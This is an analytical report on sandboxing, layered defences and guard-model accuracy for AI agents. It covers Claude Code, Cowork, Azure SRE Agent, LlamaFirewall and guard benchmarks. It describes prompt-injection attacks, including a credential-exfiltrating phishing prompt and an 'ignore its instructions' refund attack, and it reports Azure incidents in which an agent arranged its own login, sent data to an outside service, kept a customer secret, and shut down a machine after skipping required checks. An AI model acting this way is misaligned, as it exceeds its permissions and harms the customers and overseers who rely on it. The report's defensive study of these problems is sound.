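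**A sandbox on the developer's machine.** Claude Code has to work with the developer's files and tools, so running it on a separate server would make it much less useful. Anthropic first relied on permission prompts, reasoning that developers can read shell commands and know what a destructive one does. Approval fatigue set in within weeks, so Anthropic added the sandbox in the example above, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. It starts almost instantly, and developers can still approve an exception when their work requires it.

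In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, so a developer who used to get 100 prompts would now get 16. Paid testers in Anthropic's later study rarely refused a dangerous command after about 50 prompts, well above that number. The 84% figure measures interruptions, not the number of harmful actions the sandbox prevented. Cursor, a rival coding tool, reports about 40% fewer interruptions with a similar sandbox. The two companies started from different products and prompts, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's sandbox is better.

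The office workers who use Cowork need a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. Cowork therefore runs the agent's code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, using Apple's virtualization software on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows. The virtual machine has its own kernel and files, and can access only two folders on the computer: the one the user selected and a settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can cancel separately. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still hold if the agent gained full control inside it.

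At first, the whole Cowork agent ran in the virtual machine, including the loop that queries the model. No program outside could grant an exception, so a persuasive prompt or a tired user could not lead to one. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, so Claude can now help the user fix a broken virtual machine. Willison has released sandbox servers that use the same division.

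Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which connect the agent to programs such as databases, out of the virtual machine. Some had to run on the host, and the others were hard to audit and broke when the virtual machine was updated. Anthropic says moving the loop out had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code. But the tool servers are now ordinary software on the user's computer, and an administrator has to decide which of them to trust. Cowork's stronger boundary also makes it slower to start, because a full virtual machine has to boot.

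### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The agent can carry out any operation available through Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft, so a mistake could take down a customer's service.

In the first design, the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code that the model wrote were all on the same machine. Microsoft describes four incidents that led it to abandon this arrangement, none of which involved an attacker:

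- The agent's GitHub token expired during a test. It worked out the login procedure from the harness's source code, got a researcher to complete the login, and stored the new tokens for itself.
- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It found a customer's password or key in a code repository, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.
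- It had instructions to make five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines. When the logging service failed after the third, it relied on its memory of a similar case and shut one down anyway.

Microsoft moved the harness to a separate, trusted environment and gave each agent a microVM for its code and tools. The agent can freely install packages and start programs inside the microVM, but it can no longer reach the harness's files. The network boundary denies connections by default, so the upload in the second incident would now fail.

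Tools such as git still have to log in, so Microsoft gives them a placeholder instead of the real credential. When a tool makes a request, a proxy outside the microVM checks the placeholder and substitutes a short-lived credential. Each placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. An agent with a placeholder for uploading to one branch of a repository can't use it on another repository, and the agent no longer has a reason to arrange its own login when a token expires.

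These measures do not fully solve the other two problems. A customer's password can still turn up in a file the agent is allowed to read, so Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them. The shutdown is harder to prevent because the agent had permission to do it but did it at the wrong time. In Microsoft's current production setup, the agent can read without approval, a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft is also building a separate check that assesses the operation, its target and the evidence for the operation, so that low-risk changes can go ahead without a person's approval.

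Because whole teams share the agent, Microsoft also limits what it can do based on who is asking. A user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials the agent can use in that session. Someone with read-only access to a system therefore cannot get the agent to change it.

Microsoft openly describes what went wrong, but it gives no failure rates from before or after the redesign. Customers should also check their settings, because in June 2026 Microsoft listed unrestricted network access as the default mode, even though it recommended that mode only for short-term development and testing without sensitive data.

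### A limit that does not depend on the model

The best argument for a sandbox is that it works no matter what the model was told. Refusal training and text classifiers both depend on text that an attacker may have written. In a test at Anthropic, an employee pasted in a prompt from a phishing email, and Claude sent out the computer's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so a classifier had nothing suspicious to detect. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials folder or the outgoing connection would have prevented every leak.

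The same applies to mistakes by the model and to careless users. The operator only has to decide what the agent should be able to reach, without foreseeing what might cause a failure. Sandboxing also makes it easier to leave an agent unattended, and Anthropic publishes a container configuration for Claude Code for that purpose.

A sandbox is also more reliable than a list of forbidden commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews a study that tested 1,709 such lists from public code repositories. Between 69% and 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. Someone can write the same deletion in many ways, but the kernel checks the file that the program is trying to delete, regardless of how the command is written.

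Much of the technology behind sandboxes is also old and well tested. Skilled attackers had been trying to break hypervisors and system-call filters for years before anyone used them to confine agents. Anthropic reports that these standard parts have been dependable in its products, and that the failures were in software it had written around them.

A sandbox protects only what lies outside its boundary. The agent can still ruin the files in its workspace or misuse a service it has permission to use, as Azure SRE Agent did. The protection therefore weakens as the user gives the agent access to more folders, domains and accounts.

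### What researchers have measured

Rashidi's review covers 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments, published between 2023 and 2026. Seventeen are from 2026. Five propose or evaluate ways of isolating an agent, and six propose finer permissions of the kind a policy gate enforces.

Researchers have measured fairly well how much isolation slows agents down. IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party apps from each other, added less than 30% to the running time of most test queries. DeltaBox can save an agent's environment and restore it within milliseconds. There is weaker evidence that isolation protects against harm. One system that reverses an agent's actions intercepted every high-risk command and undid every change, but its developer designed the test. In the isolation and permission papers in the review, researchers typically tested their defences against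 attacks they had constructed themselves.

None of the eleven papers on isolation and permissions compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. A company choosing between a stricter sandbox and a better policy gate therefore can't learn from these papers which would stop more attacks, or how much using both would help.

The permission studies also assume that the policy is correct. Sandboxes have the same problem, since a developer in a hurry may mount the whole home folder instead of choosing the right parts. Rashidi found no study of how often people make such mistakes, and that may be the most useful thing to measure next.

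Another study in the review found that Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0% to 17.1% when researchers removed the sentence stating the permitted scope from its instructions. A sandbox would stop only those actions that crossed its boundary, so it would not prevent an agent from tidying up a folder that it has permission to change.

Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, and eight of the review's 17 categories contain only one paper, so some of the missing comparisons may exist in papers it missed.

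### Isolation hides the agent from security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their staff's computers to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack, and some depend on it to meet compliance rules. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software could not inspect what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that confines the agent also keeps the monitoring software out, and the whole virtual machine appears on the host as a single process.

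Administrators can retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. If an agent starts copying customer records, the security team may not find out until someone collects the logs. A process sandbox such as Claude Code's has less of this problem because its commands run as ordinary processes on the host. A company that chooses a virtual machine for its stronger boundary needs another way to monitor what happens inside.

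## The case for combining controls: three-layer designs

A sandbox can keep a refund agent away from the company's passwords, but it cannot detect an excessive refund. That requires a rule about refunds, which would not stop a script from reading passwords. Several companies and research groups have therefore published designs that combine controls, often in three layers.

The three layers differ from one design to the next. Saboo and Dong protect their refund agent with signed database writes, isolated code execution, and a gateway that applies fixed checks to inputs and outputs. Anthropic groups its defences by whether they apply to the agent's environment, the model, or the external content the agent reads. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source program for running agents, consists of a sandbox, a policy engine and a privacy router. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues,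 2025) presents Meta's combination of a prompt detector, a check of the agent's reasoning against its goal, and a code scanner. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defences in the research literature into an interface layer, a core layer and a runtime layer.

### What each layer does

| Design | Layer | What it inspects or limits | Estimates or enforces | What it leaves to the others |
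|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saboo and Dong | Signed writes | Whose key signed a database record, and whether the record has changed since | Enforces | Whether the change was justified |
| | Isolated code | What a script can reach and how long it runs | Enforces | Changes made through the agent's other tools |
| | Gateway | The text of prompts, replies and database commands | Enforces fixed patterns, some of which only guess at intent | What a script does while running |
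| Anthropic | Environment | Files, credentials and network addresses within reach | Enforces | Misuse of anything within reach |
| | Model | What the agent tends to do, through training, prompts, classifiers and probes | Estimates | Attacks that look like ordinary requests |
| | External content | Tools, connectors and the data they return | Permissions enforce, scanners estimate | Harmful instructions from the user |
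| OpenShell | Sandbox | System and network access of running code | Enforces | Which exceptions to allow |
| | Policy engine | The program, destination, method and path of each action | Enforces | Harmful use of a permitted action |
| | Privacy router | Which model receives which data | Enforces, once something has identified the sensitive data | What the agent does with the answer |
| LlamaFirewall | PromptGuard 2 | User messages and text from outside | Estimates | Injections without typical attack wording |
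| | AlignmentCheck | The agent's reasoning and actions, compared with the user's goal | Estimates | Insecure code written in good faith |
| | CodeShield | Code that the agent writes | Applies fixed patterns to estimate whether code is secure | Everything except code |
| Xu and colleagues | Interface | Incoming instructions and observations | Mostly estimates | Attacks that get through |
| | Core | Memory and permission to use tools | Mostly enforces | Harm that builds up over permitted steps |
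| | Runtime | The course of a whole run, and messages between agents | Mostly estimates | Keeping bad input out in the first place |

A buyer who learns only that a product has "three layers" therefore knows very little about it, because the number mostly reflects how somebody chose to group the controls. LlamaFirewall has no layer that limits what the agent can reach, and OpenShell has none that judges whether a message is an attack. The two could run together. In *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, Vaughan (2026) describes adding LlamaFirewall to OpenAI's coding agent, which already has a sandbox, and counts four layers in the result. A Google Cloud design for an agent that manages software systems has five.

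Google's designs also differ on whether a model's judgement should count as a layer. The 2025 framework by Díaz and colleagues, a forerunner of the 2026 blueprint, has two layers. The first is a policy engine that can take earlier steps into account. For example, it might require the user's approval before the agent emails outsiders just after reading data from a suspicious source. The second layer relies on models. It includes training the main model on example attacks, running guard models, and having a model predict whether a plan will end badly. Saboo and Dong's blueprint has no such layer. They assume an attacker can fool the model, so all three of their layers are ordinary code outside it.

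NVIDIA makes a similar argument for OpenShell. A long-running agent may have a shell, live credentials and the ability to rewrite its own tools, so it could tamper with a guardrail that runs in the same process. OpenShell enforces its limits from outside that process, much as a browser isolates its tabs. When a limit blocks the agent, it can propose a policy change for a developer to accept or reject. This makes the system more flexible but brings back the problem of tired people approving requests. NVIDIA's announcement includes no test results, so the case for OpenShell rests on its design.

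Anthropic's external-content layer covers a risk that the other company designs treat less directly. Auditing the code of a connector to an outside service does not make the data coming through it safe, and a third-party tool can change after the company has approved it. If a planted instruction in a tool's result leads the agent to send data out, the log will show only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to scan results before they reach the model, which can be done with a small, fast model, even though scanning adds delay and misses some attacks.

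### A $10,000 refund on a $149 order

In Saboo and Dong's example, an attacker sends a single message telling the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 for a damaged $149 order, approve the transaction, and run a script that prints the host computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys.

The gateway checks the message first. Its rule against jailbreaks is a list of five fixed phrases and one amount of money. None of these appears in the attack message, so the code as printed in the article would forward the message to the model. The article's automated test would still pass, because it uses a different message that does match the list. The demonstration is meant to be simple, but its list has the usual weakness of rules that match exact words.

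Suppose the model then does everything the attacker wants. The script runs in a gVisor sandbox with no network connection. The command that starts the sandbox doesn't pass in any of the host's environment variables, so the script can print only the sandbox's own, which contain nothing secret. But the sandbox returns the script's output to the agent. If a developer had put a payment key in the sandbox, the agent could repeat it to the customer without the script using the network. The gateway covers this case by searching replies for card numbers and certain kinds of payment key.

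The gateway also checks the database command that issues the refund. This is the layer that stops the $10,000 refund, because the command does not contain the amount 149.00. However, that amount is written into the code, so the same rule would block a correct refund on an order at any other price. A real shop would need to look up the order's total and compare it with the refund amount.

If the gateway had let the command through, the signature would not have stopped it. The refund agent has permission to sign refunds, so it can sign one for $10,000 as easily as one for $149, and the signature would pass the database's check. A valid signature shows that a particular agent's key signed the record and that nobody has altered the record since, but not that the order was damaged or that the shop owed the customer anything.

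Signatures protect against a different attack, in which someone with access to the database directly changes a $149 refund to $10,000. The altered record no longer matches its signature, and a regular audit will find the mismatch. Signatures also help investigators work out which agent issued a bad refund. The local demonstration is weaker for this purpose than the production design, because the program that verifies a signature holds the same secret key as the agent, so either could have produced it. In production, the signing key never leaves a hardware security module, and Google's access controls determine which agent may use it.

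None of the three layers would catch a customer who falsely reports damage and asks for exactly $149. The shop would need a photograph, the returned item or a person's judgement to detect the false claim.

### LlamaFirewall's scanners

Saboo and Dong write that each of their layers "covers what the others cannot". Two of LlamaFirewall's scanners, by contrast, look for some of the same attacks. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel-planning agent that reads a web page containing a planted instruction to send the user's chat history to a stranger. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier, scans the page, and the system drops the page if the classifier detects an attack. AlignmentCheck, a language model, compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request for a holiday plan. If PromptGuard 2 misses the attack, AlignmentCheck can still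 halt the run before the agent sends anything.

Meta's other example has no attacker. A coding agent finds a popular post that builds a database query in an insecure way and copies the method. PromptGuard 2 has nothing to detect because the post is not malicious. CodeShield recognises the insecure pattern and rejects the code, and the agent tries again until its code passes. Developers can also add a scanner that uses their own text patterns or prompts, according to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*.

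The published results come from AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent and CaMeL.

| Scanners in use | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | Little changed |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | Not given here |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The combined test in the last row covered only PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck, although Vaughan, who reports these figures, attributes the result to all three scanners. Chennabasappa and colleagues measured CodeShield separately. It found 79% of the insecure code in that test, and 96% of its warnings were correct.

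Together, the two scanners stopped about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agents completed about 10% fewer tasks. AlignmentCheck accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, although Meta calls it experimental. Vaughan notes that it has little to audit when the agent's model does not reveal its reasoning.

PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's private test data with a false alarm rate of 1%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*. On AgentDojo, more than two fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still got through. A likely reason for the gap is that PromptGuard 2 looks for typical jailbreak wording, and an injection can be a politely worded request.

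AgentDojo may also be too easy a test to show that an agent needs several layers. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report that one simple defence between the agent and its tools achieved perfect security on AgentDojo and three other public benchmarks.

### Backups and separate duties

PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck back each other up, because an attack fails if either one catches it. Suppose a system has three such layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, which is 100 times as many, and the second and third layers add nothing. The individual miss rates aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

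The AgentDojo figures give a rough check on whether the two scanners miss the same attacks. PromptGuard 2 alone let through 43% of the attacks that succeeded without defences (7.5 out of 17.6), and AlignmentCheck alone let through 16% (2.9 out of 17.6). If their misses were independent, using both would let through about 7%, for an attack success rate of 1.2%. If PromptGuard 2 also missed every attack that AlignmentCheck missed, the rate would stay at 2.9%. The measured rate of 1.75% is somewhat closer to the independent case. This is encouraging, but the attacks in the test did not adapt to the defences, and an attacker who knows about both scanners would look for text that neither detects.

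Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to an attacker's skill. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that if several layers rely on the same language model, one weakness in that model can affect them all. Using a different model for each layer helps, but leading models share much of their training data, so they may share weaknesses too. It is safer to base at least one layer on something other than a language model.

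Google's three layers mostly have separate duties, so the agent is safe only if every layer does its job. The sandbox, for example, cannot make up for a missing refund limit. If each layer succeeds in 99% of runs, at most 3% of runs can involve a failure, so the agent is safe in at least 97%. In general, if the layers' success rates are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three succeed is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, whether or not their failures are independent.

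Whether correlated failures harm a layered system depends on what the layers are for. If each layer has a separate duty, overlapping failures leave more runs safe than scattered ones do. When all three duties fail in the same 1% of runs, for example, the other 99% are safe. Overlap is harmful when the layers are meant to back each other up, because extra layers that miss the same attacks add no protection.

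Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the formula with a robot whose three layers are assumed to succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. The robot is then safe in at least 77% of runs. If the second layer falls to 75%, the minimum drops to 62%, and raising the other two to 99% brings it back only to 73%, so a company with one weak layer would do better to fix that layer before improving the others.

The paper's simple formula is correct, but its supposedly tighter minimum is wrong. The tighter version takes the simple formula and adds the rates at which each pair of layers fails together. The result counts a run as safe when all three layers fail, so it is a maximum. In the paper's own example, the "minimum" is 83.0%, but the exact value from the same inputs is 82.6%. The gap is small, but it overstates the system's safety, which a safety certificate should not do.

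### Are three stages the minimum?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that any adequate design must have at least three stages, because the facts needed to judge safety become available at three different times.

Their robot works in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone who is resting. Before the robot observes anything, the first stage compares its plan with the request and the home's rules. It would reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours or goes through a bathroom with the camera on. The second stage uses the robot's sensors to check whether conditions are suitable. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure and the corridor to Room 12 is dim, so the robot must skip the room and go slowly in the corridor. While the robot moves, the third stage stops it if a resident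 steps into the corridor, and limits the force of the arm that hands over the water. This stage can also send a problem back to an earlier stage, for example when someone has moved the furniture in Room 18 and the robot needs a new plan.

The argument starts from three requirements:

- Someone or something must authorise the plan before the robot acts, because physical actions are usually impossible to undo.
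- The check on the surroundings must use real observations. Guessing them in advance is unreliable, and assuming the worst would block almost everything.
- The check on movement must run during the movement, since the robot's path does not exist earlier.

Bensalem and colleagues also consider merging any two of the stages. If the first and second were merged, the combined stage would have to assess the building before observing it, or let the robot start before anyone has authorised the plan. If the first and third were merged, the combined stage would do one job before the robot starts and another while it moves, so it would still be two stages in one component. If the second and third were merged, the assessment of the surroundings would keep changing as the robot moves, and the movement controller would have no fixed conditions to rely on.

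The argument is weakest in the last case. A component that checks both the surroundings and the movement has the observations and the path, so it can meet all three requirements. It does disrupt the paper's method of certification, in which each stage passes a fixed guarantee to the next. But a designer who doesn't use that method has no reason to accept that the merged component is unsafe.

The argument is also hard to refute, because a single component that checks at three different times counts as three stages with hidden boundaries. The conclusion is therefore about when to check, and it offers little guidance on how many separate controls to buy. Bensalem and colleagues do have a good reason for making the boundaries visible, since an auditor can then measure each stage separately. They also cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but acknowledge that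 such results are consistent with their argument and do not prove it.

### From a care robot to a software agent

The central observation also applies to software. When the refund request arrives, a check on the message cannot verify that the order cost $149 unless it looks the order up. The agent gets the price from the database, and nobody knows for certain what a generated script will do until it runs. A company that checks only the first message will therefore miss facts it needs, however good the check is.

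The order of the stages is less clear in software. The robot has a complete plan before it looks around, whereas most software agents choose one action at a time and revise their plans after each result. Whether an action is authorised can also depend on what the agent finds, as with the stranger's gym booking. CaMeL is closest to the robot because it writes its whole program in advance.

The first requirement also depends on actions being irreversible, and many software actions can be undone. A developer can restore a file from version control, a database can roll back a transaction, and Sandlock holds file changes until someone accepts them. For these actions, a check after the work but before the change becomes final can be as good as one beforehand. That check would come too late for a payment, an email or a leaked password. The same agent may therefore need prior authorisation for some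 tools and not for others.

The third stage is the hardest to transfer because a robot arm needs constant correction, while a refund is a single call. Once the software has the order's total, the exact refund amount and the customer's identity, watching the database row change adds no information, so two stages may be enough. A script that runs for several minutes is more like the robot arm, and a sandbox's limits on memory and network access apply throughout the run. A long series of individually permitted actions is also more like the robot arm, which is why Xu and colleagues include a runtime layer that monitors the whole run.

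Bensalem and colleagues limit their argument to single agents. They expect that a team of agents would need a fourth layer to trace each instruction back to an authorised person.

For a software agent, listing the facts each action depends on and checking them once they are known is more useful than aiming for a particular number of layers. By this standard, Google's refund rule runs at the right point, because the order's price is already available when the rule checks the database command. The only change it needs is to look up that price.

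## How far can text filters be trusted?

A rule that compares a refund with the price of an order fails only if the price is wrong or the rule is badly written. A text filter has no comparable figure to check, so it estimates from the wording whether a message is harmful. People who build agents disagree about how much can safely depend on that estimate.

Defenders of filters point to high catch rates, such as Meta's figure for PromptGuard 2, and to how little paid attackers achieved against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Critics reply that a security boundary has to hold every time, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. Anthropic, which builds some of the strongest filters, agrees that protection in the model layer "can't stand alone". Chu adds that a control at one component of an agent cannot detect an attack that goes through another, and Kim and colleagues also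 argue that defences for single components are not enough.

A filter that misses 5% of attacks may be good enough to reduce abuse on a chat service but a poor choice as the only protection for a payment key. Much therefore depends on what share of attacks the filter misses, in what kind of text, and how many harmless messages it blocks.

### One guard in four tests

Many researchers include Llama Guard 3 in their comparisons of guard models, so it is convenient to follow from one study to the next. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested four guards and six general-purpose models on the same items from existing benchmarks, about half of them harmful and half harmless. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen guards on several test sets,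 though its developers have a competing product. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set four guards to a false alarm rate of 1% on 10,000 harmless chat messages, then tested them on 647 harmful requests, each phrased three ways with the same intent.

| Test of Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | Harmful items | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
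| Young | 935 harmful requests and jailbreaks | 22% | 2.7% |
| Hu | About 600, from six benchmarks | 65.5% | Below 33%, the average for general-purpose models |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, English | 4,417 attacks | 71% | No harmless items |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Russian | The same 4,417, translated | 60% | No harmless items |
| Karne | 647 requests | 15% to 94%, depending on phrasing | 1%, by design |

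The guard is the same in every row, but its recall ranges from 15% to 94%, so a vendor could truthfully quote almost any number in the table. Young's figure is probably low partly because most of the harmful prompts were jailbreak attempts, and jailbreaking is not one of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories.

Other guards did better in Young's test. Qwen3Guard caught 82% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked about 9% of the harmless ones. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, caught 78% and wrongly blocked about 8%.

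In Hu's results, all four guards with specialised safety training had fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but not all of them caught more harmful items. ShieldGemma, Google's guard, missed half of the harmful items. Llama 3.1 8B, the general-purpose model from which Meta built Llama Guard 3, missed only 8% of them but flagged 85% of harmless items, which makes it useless as a filter.

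False alarm rates vary as much as recall does. In Young's test, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 wrongly blocked 12% of harmless prompts. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which presents a rival classifier, reports that the same IBM model flagged 54.9% of 532 harmless items from the BeaverTails benchmark. The rival classifier flagged 47.4% of the same items, so they are evidently difficult. BeaverTails labels each question and its answer as a pair, so a harmless item may contain an alarming question with a safe answer.

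### Unfamiliar prompts

Young tested guards on prompts from public datasets and on 145 prompts written for the study, which could not have been in any guard's training data. All of the guards were less accurate on the new prompts, with Qwen3Guard's accuracy falling from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that some developers may have trained on the public test prompts, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove it.

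Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison, however, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard that approves nearly everything will be much less accurate on the new set even if its ability to detect harm has not changed. Young's totals allow a separate estimate of recall, assuming each guard handles harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

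| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Estimated recall, public prompts | Estimated recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The three guards that did best on public prompts lost around half of their recall or more on unfamiliar ones. Llama Guard 3 barely changed, because it caught few harmful prompts in either group. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little they lose on unfamiliar prompts, but that standard puts first an older Granite model that few buyers would want, since its accuracy was about 50% on both groups. The 145 prompts are also a small sample, and Young wrote them to be hard.

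In the same tests, two guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of responses, and the older Granite model did it in 11.1%. As with NeMo's content-safety rails, the software around a guard must not treat a reply it can't parse as approval.

Karne asked which harmful requests the guards catch. Catching a request adds little if the main model would have refused it anyway, so the requests that matter are those the model would answer. Karne sampled eight responses to each request from Google's Gemma 4 31B and counted the request as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests in the phrasing it answered most often.

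| Guard, at a 1% false alarm rate | Share caught of the requests Gemma refused | Share caught of the requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% |

Every guard did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. Automated graders and human annotators both judged most of the answers harmful, so the guards were not just missing mild questions. A common summary measure, which scores how well a guard ranks harmful messages above harmless ones, stayed above 0.85 for most guards and did not reveal the problem at all. Allowing a 10% false alarm rate narrowed the gap but did not close it.

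These results weaken the case for filters more than a low average recall does, because they suggest that a guard and the model it protects tend to make the same mistakes. Training can reduce this weakness. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on several phrasings of both harmful and harmless requests, the guard's recall on answered requests rose from 24% to 89%, and it also improved on benchmarks it had not been trained on. An earlier attempt reached 98% recall but blocked more harmless text.

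### Other languages, long conversations and tool output

The Russian test in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* allows a direct comparison with English because it uses translations of the same attacks. Llama Guard 4's recall fell from 66% in English to 53% in Russian, a slightly larger drop than Llama Guard 3's. Recall for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard rose from 85% to 87%. A company that serves Russian speakers can therefore find a guard that catches attacks about equally well in both languages, but it has to test for this.

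There is little evidence on how filters perform in long conversations. Young and Hu tested only single messages, while Uber tested attacks over several turns. Attacks can also span several sessions. For example, a document an agent reads today can alter its stored memory and affect its behaviour weeks later. Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark that measures such attacks, so nobody knows how well filters work against them.

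There is more evidence about tool output, though much of it concerns the main model's own resistance rather than a separate filter. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for the model, which were 99.99% robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive through web pages, files and other outside content. That means 1 in 10,000 direct injections succeeds, compared with about 1 in 35 indirect ones. An agent that reads hundreds of web pages a day is exposed mainly to indirect injections. PromptGuard 2's misses on AgentDojo and Llama Guard 3's false alarms on search results show that filters have similar trouble with tool output.

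### Why two guards disagree

Some disagreements between guards come from differences in their policies rather than from errors. If an agent gives a customer the wrong date for an election, Llama Guard 3 should label the reply unsafe because it has a category for elections. ShieldGemma's policy covers only sexual content, dangerous content, harassment and hate, so the same reply is safe under its policy. A benchmark that labels the reply "harmful" would count ShieldGemma's answer as a miss, even though ShieldGemma applied its own policy correctly.

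Some published comparisons test filters on content their policies don't cover. Hu attributes ShieldGemma's many misses on BeaverTails to its narrow policy. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that the largest ShieldGemma model flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. Misinformation is not in ShieldGemma's policy, so these figures mostly reflect the policy's scope rather than poor detection or a language gap.

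A result in *GuardNet* (2026) may have a similar explanation. A detector from the company Protect AI scored a perfect 1.0 on a test that overlapped with public data, and zero on 200 prompts from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. *GuardNet*, which presents a rival detector, treats this as evidence of memorisation. But Protect AI's detector is meant to find prompt injections, and the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful. It could score zero by correctly finding no injections in them.

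When judges work from the same written policy, they agree much more. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items under the benchmarks' stated policies. The two models' agreement with each other was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Companies need different rules, so some guards, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and PolicyLM, let each company supply its own policy. A short-video service may need rules about young users, and a gaming forum may need rules about cheating. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply such policies to 1,000 multi-turn conversations. The model had to list every rule that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5 did best, and its list was exactly right for 54.0% of conversations when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9% when the policy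 also used invented concepts.

Exact agreement is a strict standard. The policies average about 20 rules, and a model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 right in only 54% of cases. One wrong rule often makes no difference to a filter that only has to block or allow. The drop for interacting rules is more worrying, because real policies have many exceptions. For example, a return period might be 30 days, except for faulty goods, unless the customer opened the box. Developers should put policies like this in code where they can.

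### What a 1% false alarm rate means in use

Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 90 harmful messages and misses 10. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Of the 1,089 flagged messages, 90, or about 8%, are harmful.

Improving recall hardly helps with this. With perfect recall, the filter would flag 1,099 messages, of which about 9% would be harmful. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would reduce the number of flagged messages to about 190, of which nearly half would be harmful.

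The better choice of model also depends on how rare harm is. In Hu's test, OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful items and had a false alarm rate of 10%, while Qwen2.5 32B missed 9% and had a false alarm rate of 19%. If 1% of messages are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, OLMo makes about 10 errors per 100 messages and Qwen about 19. If 10% are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo's errors are equivalent to about 63 false alarms per 100 messages and Qwen's to about 25. To choose between the two using a benchmark in which half the items are harmful, a buyer also needs to know how common harm is on their service and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

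For agents, false alarms accumulate over the steps of a task. If a harmless task involves 50 checks, each with a 1% false alarm rate, and false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one check interrupts the task is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's auto mode, the chance is about 18%. To keep it below 5%, each check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

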